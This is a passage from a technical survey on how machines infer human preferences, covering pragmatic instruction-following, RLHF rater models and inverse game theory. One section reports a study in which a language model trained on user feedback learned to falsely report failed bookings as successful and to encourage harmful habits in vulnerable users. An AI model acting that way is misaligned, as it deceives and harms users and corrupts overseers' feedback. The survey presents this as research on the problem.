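| "green" | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| "circle" | 17% | 24% | 35% |

People chose the green circle about twice as often as a literal listener would, and more often than the model predicts. But most people who heard "circle" still chose the blue one, which had stood out from the start.

To understand people, a machine needs an accurate model of how they speak, and whether they are good pragmatic listeners matters less. The evidence that people choose informative words is fairly consistent.

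### Telling a machine what to do or what is valuable

A speaker who wants a machine to act well can give an *instruction*, such as "take that mushroom", or a *description*, such as "green ones are good". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, model the choice between them. Their speaker wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible over H decisions, of which only the first is in view:

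$$U = \frac1H\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac1H\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

The first term is the reward the listener will earn now, and the second is its average reward over situations it might meet later. H is called the *horizon*. At H = 1 the listener needs help with a single choice, and at large H it will make most of its choices without help.

In their game, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2 and red does nothing. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a plain cap does nothing. Each patch holds three different mushrooms, and the tourist takes one.

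A literal tourist who is instructed to pick a certain mushroom does so if it is available and otherwise picks at random. A literal tourist who is given a description learns the value of one feature, assumes that the values of the other features average out to zero, and usually picks the mushroom that looks best on that basis.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted, a plain and a striped mushroom, all red. The researchers' formulas give these average rewards per patch:

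| The guide's advice | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.86 | **0.71** | 0.64 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The advice about green is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green to pick, but it is the best thing to say when the tourist has three more patches to visit. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift from instructions to descriptions when they simulated all 84 possible patches.

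People then played the guide. The 99 participants who remained after attention checks each advised 28 tourists, who had one, two or four patches to visit. They mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to those with more, and 96 of the 99 used both. They never saw what the tourists did with the advice, so they must have worked out for themselves what would help.

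### What an instruction reveals about reward

A pragmatic listener can run this model backwards. Someone told to take the spotted red mushroom learns that spots are probably better than stripes, but little about green. The listener also has to judge how far ahead the speaker was thinking. If it doesn't know the horizon, it can average over the possibilities:

$$P(\theta \mid s, u) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\sum_{H} P(H)\; P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid \theta, s, H)$$

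Here u is the advice, s is the patch in view, and θ gives the values of the features. Advice given as an instruction suggests that the speaker is concerned with this patch, so the listener should be careful about applying it elsewhere, while advice given as a description suggests that the speaker has later patches in mind.

Sumers and colleagues gave the participants' 2,772 pieces of advice to different listeners and measured how much each would then earn on an average patch, where perfect choices earn 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners that each assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, one that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred it earned 0.94. Most of the gain came from instructions, which leave more unsaid.

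Surprisingly, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it. Even when people could see the number of patches, they evidently didn't plan exactly as the theory predicts, and a listener that made some allowance for this did a little better. The order reversed when each listener used the advice as a starting point for learning by trial and error. After 25 choices, the listener that knew the horizon had lost 9.4 points of reward, compared with 9.6 for the one that inferred it and 12.1 for a learner with no advice.

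This partly answers Milli and Dragan's warning about machines that assume they are being taught, because a machine can infer the speaker's purpose along with the reward. But every participant was trying to help a tourist, so the experiment shows only that a machine can cope with not knowing how far ahead a helpful speaker is looking. It doesn't test speakers who aren't thinking about the listener. The researchers also chose the setting for the speaker's reliability because it suited their best listeners on this same advice, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

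Under the model, a speaker who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate. In the example with two patches, claiming that spots are worth 2 would raise the tourist's average reward from 0.71 to 0.82, because the tourist would hesitate less. Participants regularly told the truth instead, even when it earned the tourist less. A machine built to assume honesty could therefore draw firmer conclusions from their descriptions than this one did.

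### Inferring a shared plan

The speaker in the mushroom game only talks, but someone cooking with a robot also moves about the kitchen, and their movements can clarify what they mean. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS that uses both words and movements. In one of their examples, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, so the assistant should bring three of each.

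CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan π for both of them. The person carries out their own half, expects the assistant to do the rest, and sometimes mentions a few of the steps. A language model estimates how likely somebody would be to use the observed words for those steps. In slightly simplified form, the belief about the goal g and the plan is

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{words, actions}) \;\propto\; P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

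The assistant's own actions are deliberately left out of the product. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far could take its inaction to be part of the person's plan and conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

After updating its belief, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the plans it still considers possible. If a person asks it to open a red door and there are two, it can choose the one that leads to both gems the person might want.

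Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household tasks. They compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that carried out the instruction without considering the goal:

| | Gems: belief in the true goal | Gems: share of help that was right | Household: belief in the true goal | Household: share of help that was right |
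|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 63% | 87% |
| Words only | 55% | 90% | 37% | 59% |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% | 25% | 61% |
| Literal assistant | – | 65% | – | 64% |

On the gem puzzles, plans made with the alternatives took 26% to 68% longer. (GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, gave the true gem 29%, barely better than guessing among four.)

One hundred people also judged the gem puzzles. Their average answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the best way to help. So people do seem to use context when they listen, at least when they can see what the speaker is doing, which they couldn't in the games with coloured shapes.

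The comparison favours CLIPS in some ways, because the researchers wrote the puzzles and the simulated person normally followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. CLIPS checks every possible goal, which would become impractical with many more goals, and it can't ask clarifying questions.

The speaker in the paper's model mentions a random selection of the important steps in the plan. It doesn't compare what the listener would learn from different selections, so despite the paper's title, it isn't pragmatic in the full sense of the rational speech act model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose this design because finding an equilibrium, where speaker and listener reason about each other's reasoning, takes a lot of computation. Much of what looks like pragmatic inference can apparently come from knowing what the speaker is trying to do.

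### When the words are hard to hear

The same approach helps when the listener isn't sure what the words were. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFToM*, consider a robot that can't tell whether someone making a salad asked for a tomato or a potato. Say that the sound alone favours "potato" by 60% to 40%, and the person's actions make a tomato nine times as likely to be what they need. Multiplying the two kinds of evidence gives tomato a probability of

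$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

SIFToM first transcribes the speech and turns it into a task for the robot. If the task is valid and likely enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the system infers which goals would explain the person's actions and combines those goals with the transcript.

Ying and colleagues recorded instructions from five people and added noise, accents and mispronounced words to make 3,080 recordings. SIFToM identified the right task 74% of the time, compared with 80% for human listeners and 70% for a version of Google's Gemini with access to both the transcripts and the actions. Accuracy was 64% using the transcripts alone and 44% using the actions alone.

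SIFToM did this using the same transcripts as the 64% system, errors included. Gemini made far fewer transcription errors when it worked from speech alone, but it also found the right task only 64% of the time.

### Do language models make these inferences?

CLIPS and SIFToM use language models for one part of the calculation and a separate program to reason about plans. A current language model may be able to do both.

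*On the Same Wavelength* (2025) tests this with a party game. A speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites, and the listener guesses the number. For example, on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), a speaker given the number 70 gave the clue "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. Across 100 such problems, the largest models were almost as accurate as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. The strongest models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are no longer new.

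The researchers also added the rational speech act calculation, with a language model as the literal listener and as the source of other clues the speaker could have given. This did not significantly improve models' understanding of clues, but it did significantly improve the clues they gave.

Smaller models have more trouble. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models often fall back on literal readings. The researchers had models write their own practice problems and trained them to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. The 3/4 in the example with the faces comes from the same reasoning. The training raised the average accuracy of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, by about 5 percentage points on three tests, and brought the larger one to within a point of estimated human performance.

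Some of that gain came from practice with hints of any kind. When Park and colleagues trained the larger model without the comparison, it scored 84.6% on a general test of implied meaning and 84.3% on a test of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. With the comparison it scored 85.8% and 86.5%, gains of 1.2 and 2.2 points. These gains are weak evidence that the comparison helps, because each score had a standard error of about 2.7 points on the first test and 1.4 on the second.

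A harder test is to act on a preference that nobody states. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a model three episodes of a person's past behaviour and then give it a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. The revised version includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the language models carried out the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, but often in a way the person wouldn't have wanted.

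The researchers counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the right one. These are the averages for GPT-5.5, which received the past behaviour as a written log:

| | Plans straight from the log | Writes down the preference first | Is told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences about where and how | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Preferences about the order of tasks | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

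For the first kind of preference, nearly all the difficulty was working out what the person wanted. Preferences about order were hard to follow even when the model already knew them. The model had the same evidence in the first two columns of each row, so it could infer more than it used when the researchers didn't have it state the preference.

Xu and colleagues call this pragmatic inference, but the log represents ordinary past behaviour rather than deliberate teaching. A machine that interprets people literally could in principle find the preference too.

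### Getting the hint without modelling the speaker

A right answer doesn't show how the listener reached it. In the example with the two faces, a listener chooses the face without a hat whether it assumes the speaker is being informative or is picking true words at random. A language model might also have seen enough similar exchanges to give the usual interpretation without reasoning from either assumption. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) raises the same doubt about people.

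For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, since someone who wants a tomato just needs the robot to bring one. It matters when the speaker is unusual. Suppose the listener learns that the speaker doesn't know the word "hat". The speaker could then only have said "glasses" about either face, so the probability of the face without a hat should fall from 3/4 back to 1/2. A listener that has only learned to associate "glasses" with that face will still choose it just as confidently.

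Changing the speaker while keeping the words the same would therefore be a better test than counting right answers. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) compares children and adults as speakers and reports that listeners interpret a message differently depending on how well they think the speaker reasons.

With an explicit model, an engineer can make the change directly by removing a word from the speaker's options or lowering α. Sumers and colleagues' listener would also draw different conclusions from the same instruction if it learned that the tourist had four patches to visit instead of one. A language model might do the same when told about the speaker, but the scores on these three evaluations don't show whether it would.

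## What do raters believe about the system they are training?

People who rate a machine's outputs usually know that it will learn from their answers. They are effectively choosing what it should do next time, and a sensible choice depends on what they think it can do. A driving instructor might admire an expert who takes a corner at speed but would still tell a nervous pupil to brake.

Developers collect such ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's choices and train the system to score highly on it. The outputs people rate are pieces of text for a chatbot and often short clips of behaviour for a robot.

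### The usual model of a rater

Write R(σ) for the total reward of everything that happens in a clip σ. Most RLHF methods assume that a rater prefers clip σ₁ to clip σ₂ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp(R(\sigma_1))}{\exp(R(\sigma_1)) + \exp(R(\sigma_2))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)]\big)}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, applied to a choice between two options, so the probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward between them. The developers look for the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most likely.

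The formula gives the same answer whether the rater thinks the machine is an expert or a novice, and whether or not the machine will copy the preferred clip. It therefore makes the isolation assumption, that the rater judges the clips as if no learner existed. It can't account for ratings meant as encouragement, such as the praise people gave virtual dogs.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A delivery robot can take a path beside a cliff or a safe path further inland. The cliff path is worth 10 to a robot that can follow it and −5 on average to one that often falls. The safe path is worth 4 to either robot. Two raters agree on all these values and watch the same two clips, in which the robot completes each path without trouble. They disagree only about p, the probability that the robot will be able to follow the cliff path after training. To a rater, the cliff path is worth

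$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$$

which is more than 4 when p is above 0.6. If the raters otherwise choose by the formula above, they answer very differently:

| Rater's p | Worth of the cliff path | Worth of the safe path | Chance of preferring the cliff path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 4 | 98.9% |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.1% |

Fitting the usual model to the doubtful rater's answers gives the cliff clip a value 4.5 lower than the safe one, although this rater thinks a successful trip along the cliff is worth 6 more. If half the raters are confident and half are doubtful, the model gives the two clips equal value, although none of the raters believes they are equally good.

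A lower β wouldn't fix this, and neither would more ratings of the same two clips, because the choice depends on both what raters value and what they think of the robot. A rater who trusts the robot completely but hates seeing it near the edge, and so values the successful trip at −0.5, would give exactly the same answers as the doubtful rater.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The usual model also leaves out what happens after a clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, so the usual model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

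They propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how much the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

V\*(s) is the value of being in state s and behaving optimally from then on, so each term is the amount lost by taking action a instead of the best one. Raters then tend to prefer the clip with less regret:

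$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)\big)}$$

Judging decisions can also give a machine more information than judging outcomes. Suppose a bet loses 10 half the time. It is worth taking if it wins 11 the other half, but not if it wins 9. A rater who looks only at outcomes, and makes no mistakes, ranks winning above not betting and not betting above losing in both cases, so the machine can't work out whether to bet. A rater who looks at decisions prefers betting when the prize is 11, even if the bet loses, and prefers not betting when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that a machine with unlimited ratings of this kind can always recover a reward function with the right optimal behaviour.

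They tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The regret model predicted the choices better, but the gain was fairly small and both models left a lot unexplained. The published losses convert to an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57% for people's actual answers under the regret model, compared with 54% under the usual model and 50% for a coin toss. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few ratings. With many ratings, both models did well.

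But V\* and Q\* describe a perfect agent. A rater who follows the regret model always prefers the cliff path, because a perfect robot would earn 10 there, and taking the safe path would waste 6. The rater's real opinion of the robot still doesn't matter, because the model assumes they are certain it will act perfectly.

### Adding the rater's belief

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put the rater's opinion into the formula. They suppose that the rater imagines how the machine will behave after training, and call this imagined policy π_belief. Its *advantage*,

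$$A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s)$$

is how much better action a is than what the imagined machine would get on average from state s. The rater then prefers σ₁ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big) + \exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}$$

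where α does the same job as β. If the imagined machine is perfect, this is the regret model with discounting added. On the cliff, both paths start at the same place, so V cancels and the difference between them is 15p − 9. With α = 1, this gives the percentages in the table above.

Dandekar and colleagues define the best belief for a rater to hold as one whose ratings would produce the best machine that training can achieve with the available clips. This isn't necessarily the belief that the machine is perfect, or that it will stay as it is. If the machine could learn any behaviour and had unlimited, error-free ratings, raters should assume it is perfect. But if a robot has a poor sense of balance, its raters should allow for that.

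Their main theorem limits the damage from a wrong belief. Suppose a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ. If J\* is the expected reward of the machine trained with the ideal belief, and J_δ that of the machine trained by this rater, then

$$J_\delta \;\ge\; J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

A rater who is sure the robot can follow the cliff path, when it often falls, misjudges that path by 15. With γ = 0.9, the theorem limits the robot's loss to 150. The robot loses 9, because it earns −5 instead of 4. The limit is loose because it allows for a robot that faces the same bad decision at every step. A refined version accounts for how often the robot reaches the junction, and gives a limit of 15 if the robot reaches it only once, at the start.

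The proof assumes one-step clips, raters who make no accidental errors and a machine that learns a separate action for each state. When there are several mistakes, Dandekar and colleagues replace δ with the largest one. This seems to work only if the mistakes are at different junctions, because a rater who overrates one path at a junction and underrates the other makes two errors that add up.

They also ran a simulation on a small grid with two cliffs, where the robot moves at random some of the time. Simulated raters chose between paths on the basis of how often they thought it did so. The table shows the trained robot's average reward:

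| Raters assume | Robot never moves at random | 10% of the time | 30% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief worked best for three of the four robots. For the robot that made 10% of its moves at random, raters did better when they assumed it made none. When the robot moved at random half the time, raters who assumed 10% trained a worse robot than those who assumed 0%, even though 10% was closer to the truth. Correct beliefs are a reasonable aim, but partly correcting a wrong belief could make the training worse.

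### One video of a crash

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings by asking 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. They told everyone that the answers would help improve the car. One group first saw a video in which the car obeyed the law and overtook safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video.

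Everybody then rated 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and in each pair the car covered the same route for the same length of time. In one clip the car drove faster but left less room for error, for instance by overtaking a slow driver instead of staying behind.

All three groups rated the same clips, so the usual model and the regret model both predict no difference between the groups' ratings. But people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe video. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

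Attention checks removed many participants, leaving 46 people per group in the final comparison, which used only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence. The result is therefore less certain than you might expect from the number of recruits.

A crash might also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues partly addressed this by asking which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated the replies for safety and gave lower scores to the group that had seen the crash, so the video probably lowered their opinion of the car. A stronger test would show everyone the crash and tell half of them that a different car was responsible.

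### Training the raters

Another approach is to leave the model alone and change the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's ratings in a delivery game fit either the usual model, which adds up the rewards in a clip, or the regret model. These are the effects on how well each model predicted the ratings:

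| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards adding up rewards | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Taught it in one game, then asked for ratings in another | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small effect | Not significant |

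For the last row, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups had to say which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. Even changing the question like this can shift people's ratings, though not always as intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted people towards another.

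Ratings that fit the model better usually, but not always, produced better reward functions. People who learned to add up rewards followed the usual model closely, but the machine did worse with their ratings than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that the usual model can't recover.

Teaching people to judge by regret has a different risk, because they learn to compare the machine with a perfect one. A well-trained rater would send the robot along the cliff even if it often falls. Dandekar and colleagues would advise telling that rater about the falls.

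Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. They could check the results because they had told participants what every coin and collision was worth. A developer who trains people to rate a chatbot's answers has no equivalent list of what the raters value, and would find it hard to tell whether the training had changed the raters' values or just how they express them.

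### When does informing raters become manipulation?

A video can correct a false belief about a machine or create one. Dandekar and colleagues say this depends on whether the video fairly represents what the machine does. They recommend telling raters about known limitations and, between rounds of training, showing them unfiltered recordings of the current machine, including its failures.

This rule is sensible, but it leaves a gap in their theory. The recordings show the machine as it is now, while the ideal belief is about the machine after training. Suppose honest recordings of an early robot leave every rater with p = 0.3. They all choose the safe path, so the robot learns to earn 4, even if it could have learned to follow the cliff path and earn 10. A developer could prevent this by showing only the robot's best attempts, but raters would have trouble telling that apart from advertising.

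Fair recordings also don't settle what to do when people's preferences change. In an assistance game, θ stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change over time and let the machine's actions change it:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including their beliefs and emotions. An honest warning and flattery can therefore have the same mathematical representation.

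In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will convert him whenever it expects to interact with him for more than two steps. If it always goes by his initial preferences, it won't show him conspiracy theories. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

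We can't tell from the numbers alone which version of Bob to listen to. The same numbers could describe a reluctant piano pupil who comes to love playing, and most people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages influence people wouldn't want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

A system can learn to influence its raters without help from the developer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to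 talk users out of the trip.

A user who gives a thumbs-up when the system falsely reports booking a ticket is sincere, because they want the ticket and believe they have it. A reward model that doesn't account for this belief learns to reward reports of successful bookings, whether or not the ticket exists.

In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, but only some rewarded the model for giving it. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

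The results show that ratings can stay high because the system has misled the raters. They don't show how often this happens with real people, because the users were language models too, and the researchers had written some of them to be gullible. Under Dandekar and colleagues' rule, a developer would have to show users the failed bookings as well as the cheerful messages.

### What are raters' judgements for?

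How much a developer may steer raters also depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Raters answer as the designers would if they had the time. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.
- **Evidence.** Raters know something the designers don't, either about a matter of fact or about what their community thinks.
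- **Authority.** Raters represent the public and help decide how the system should behave. The designers have a reason to follow their decision even when they think it is wrong.

Coaching raters towards the designers' answers makes sense for extension, where it amounts to training staff. It defeats the purpose of evidence, because the designers get their own opinions back. Coyne considers it incompatible with authority, which depends on the raters' independence. Giving raters accurate information about how often a robot falls seems compatible with all three.

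Developers have given raters different roles, often without saying so. In Coyne's reading, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT treats raters as an extension of its researchers. The researchers screened candidates partly by how often their answers matched the researchers' answers. Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants treated raters mainly as a source of evidence and let them interpret those words for themselves. Coyne also finds mixed signals in OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which raters could have taken as a question about company policy, their own views or their community's views.

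His main recommendation is to split the rating task into separate questions and choose a role for each. He would use extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence for the right dose of a medicine, and authority for whether the chatbot should take sides on a political controversy.

The cliff question could be split in the same way. Engineers can test whether the robot can follow the path, which is a question of fact, while raters judge how bad a fall is compared with a slow delivery, which is a question of values. If the engineers estimate p at 0.7 and the raters supply the values 10, −5 and 4, the cliff path is worth 5.5 and the robot should take it, regardless of what the raters would have guessed about its balance. Splitting the question doesn't settle every conflict, because somebody still has to decide how much each answer counts, and Coyne leaves open who that should be.

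He explicitly drops the isolation assumption in some of the questions he suggests for the authority role, which ask whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. To answer them, raters have to think about what will happen because of their answer. A machine that learns from those answers needs a model of what raters expect to happen, and it has to allow for the possibility that someone who expects to be outvoted will exaggerate.

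## What can be inferred from behaviour shaped by other people?

People also act with other people in mind. If someone forgets that a machine is watching, the isolation assumption holds exactly, but they can still do things for the sake of a friend in the room.

Suppose a guest accepts a second slice of a friend's home-made cake. A machine has to work out whether the guest likes this sort of cake, and starts at 50%. The slice is worth 2 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and declining is worth 0. If the machine considers the guest alone, with β = 1, then

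$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{likes it}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{dislikes it}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+1} \approx 0.27$$

The machine becomes 77% confident that the guest likes the cake. If the guest does the same on three visits, it becomes 97% confident.

But the guest may also want to please the host, and value the host's pleasure at 3. A guest who likes the cake then values accepting at 5 and accepts 99% of the time, while one who dislikes it values accepting at 2 and accepts 88% of the time. If a machine accounts for this, one acceptance raises its confidence that the guest likes the cake from 50% to only 53%, and three raise it to 59%. A refusal would change its estimate more, making it 95% confident that the guest dislikes the cake, compared with 86% for a machine that ignores the host.

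The guest might also care about looking polite, or follow a family rule about finishing whatever they are offered. These motives would lead to different behaviour in other situations. A guest who cares about the host's feelings has less reason to eat a shop-bought cake, and one who cares about their own reputation has less reason to eat when nobody is looking. A guest with a strict rule would eat the cake in both cases.

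IRL doesn't have to make this mistake, since an engineer can let the reward depend on the host's pleasure. But the guest's behaviour may not show how much the cake and the host's pleasure each matter to them. A guest who likes the cake and ignores the host might value accepting a slice at 2. A guest who dislikes the cake but cares about the host might value the cake at −1 and the host's pleasure at 3, which also adds up to 2. Both accept equally often, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more visits to the same host.

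### Helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how an observer can infer such motives from movement. In their model, agent i wants to reach an object, and agent j may want an object too, or may want to help or hinder i. If j has a social goal, its reward for action A^j in state S is

$$R^j(S, A^j) = \rho_o\,\mathbb{E}_{A^i}\big[R^i(S, A^i)\big] - c(S, A^j)$$

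The expectation is i's reward, averaged over what j expects i to do, and c is the cost of j's own action. The weight ρ_o sets how much j cares about i, and is positive if j is a helper and negative if j is a hinderer.

Suppose that clearing a boulder out of i's way lowers j's own reward by 3 and raises i's expected reward by 1.5. This is worth doing only if ρ_o, the weight j puts on i's reward, is above 2, so an observer who sees j do it learns something about how much j cares as well as whether j wants to help or hinder i. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer both agents' goals together, so it doesn't need to know i's goal in advance.

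The researchers showed 20 adults 96 clips of a large and a small figure in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one, and in some scenes it could also push a boulder. The participants judged whether the large figure wanted the flower or the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. Their average judgements correlated with the model's at 0.83. A rival model, which used ten visual cues such as the distance between the figures, reached 0.77 after the researchers fitted it to the participants' answers.

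That gap is small. The stronger evidence for the planning model is that it did well on helping (0.86) and hindering (0.81), even though helping could mean pushing the small figure, clearing its path or just getting out of its way.

In the formula, j cares about i's reward as a fixed quantity. Real people's concerns can be circular, as when the host enjoys the guest's enjoyment and the guest enjoys the host's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss utility functions that allow for this and call them a partial solution. They also point out that other people can influence a preference in different ways. Someone may follow a norm because it's convenient, while a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants. A machine that mistakes the first kind of influence for the second will keep following a norm for somebody who would happily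 drop it.

### Working out everyone's payoffs

When each person's choice depends on everybody else's, the observer faces a problem in *inverse game theory*. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated traffic, describes each player's utility by weights on known features. The observer looks for weights that make the players' joint actions an equilibrium, usually a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

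Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge every morning, and the first always goes while the second always waits. An observer who studied only the second driver might conclude that they enjoy waiting. An observer who considers both can explain the same behaviour by a dislike of crashes, and would expect the second driver to go if the first ever stopped.

Many different payoffs can explain the same behaviour. As Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, payoffs of zero for every player fit any equilibrium, just as a reward of zero fits any behaviour in IRL. They therefore try to recover all the payoffs that fit, and leave the choice among them until later.

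Even this can be impossible if the players are in an exact equilibrium. If the second driver always waits, the observer learns only that waiting is at least as good for them as going. If the driver instead goes one morning in 1,000, the two actions must be equally good for them, because a player in an exact equilibrium does equally well with every action they use. The observer would need about 3,000 mornings to have a 95% chance of seeing the driver go even once, and rarer actions take longer to see. Barbara and colleagues prove that if actions can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of observations is enough.

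One remedy is to assume the players are only roughly in equilibrium, so each loses at most α on average compared with their best strategy. With α = 0.01, the driver who goes once in 1,000 mornings could lose up to 10 each time, because 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The observer then no longer has to treat an occasional slip as a sign of indifference. But a small α can greatly increase the number of observations needed.

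People may not be anywhere near equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes work on online advertising auctions that makes the weaker assumption that bidders learn from experience well enough to do about as well, in the long run, as they would have with the best fixed strategy.

Mistakes can even make people's preferences easier to infer. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) considers games in which one side moves first, such as a shop that sets prices before customers respond. A perfectly rational customer never buys an inferior product, so their purchases can't show how much less they value it, but if they sometimes buy it by mistake, how often they do so shows the difference. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a product they choose half as often as another is worth about 0.69 less to them.

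Inverse game theory usually makes its own isolation assumption, that the players think about each other but not about the observer. But a bidder who knows the auctioneer will use estimates from the bids to set next month's minimum price has a reason to bid low.

Knowing people's payoffs may also not be enough to predict what they will do next. The drivers could swap roles and still be in equilibrium, with their dislike of crashes unchanged.

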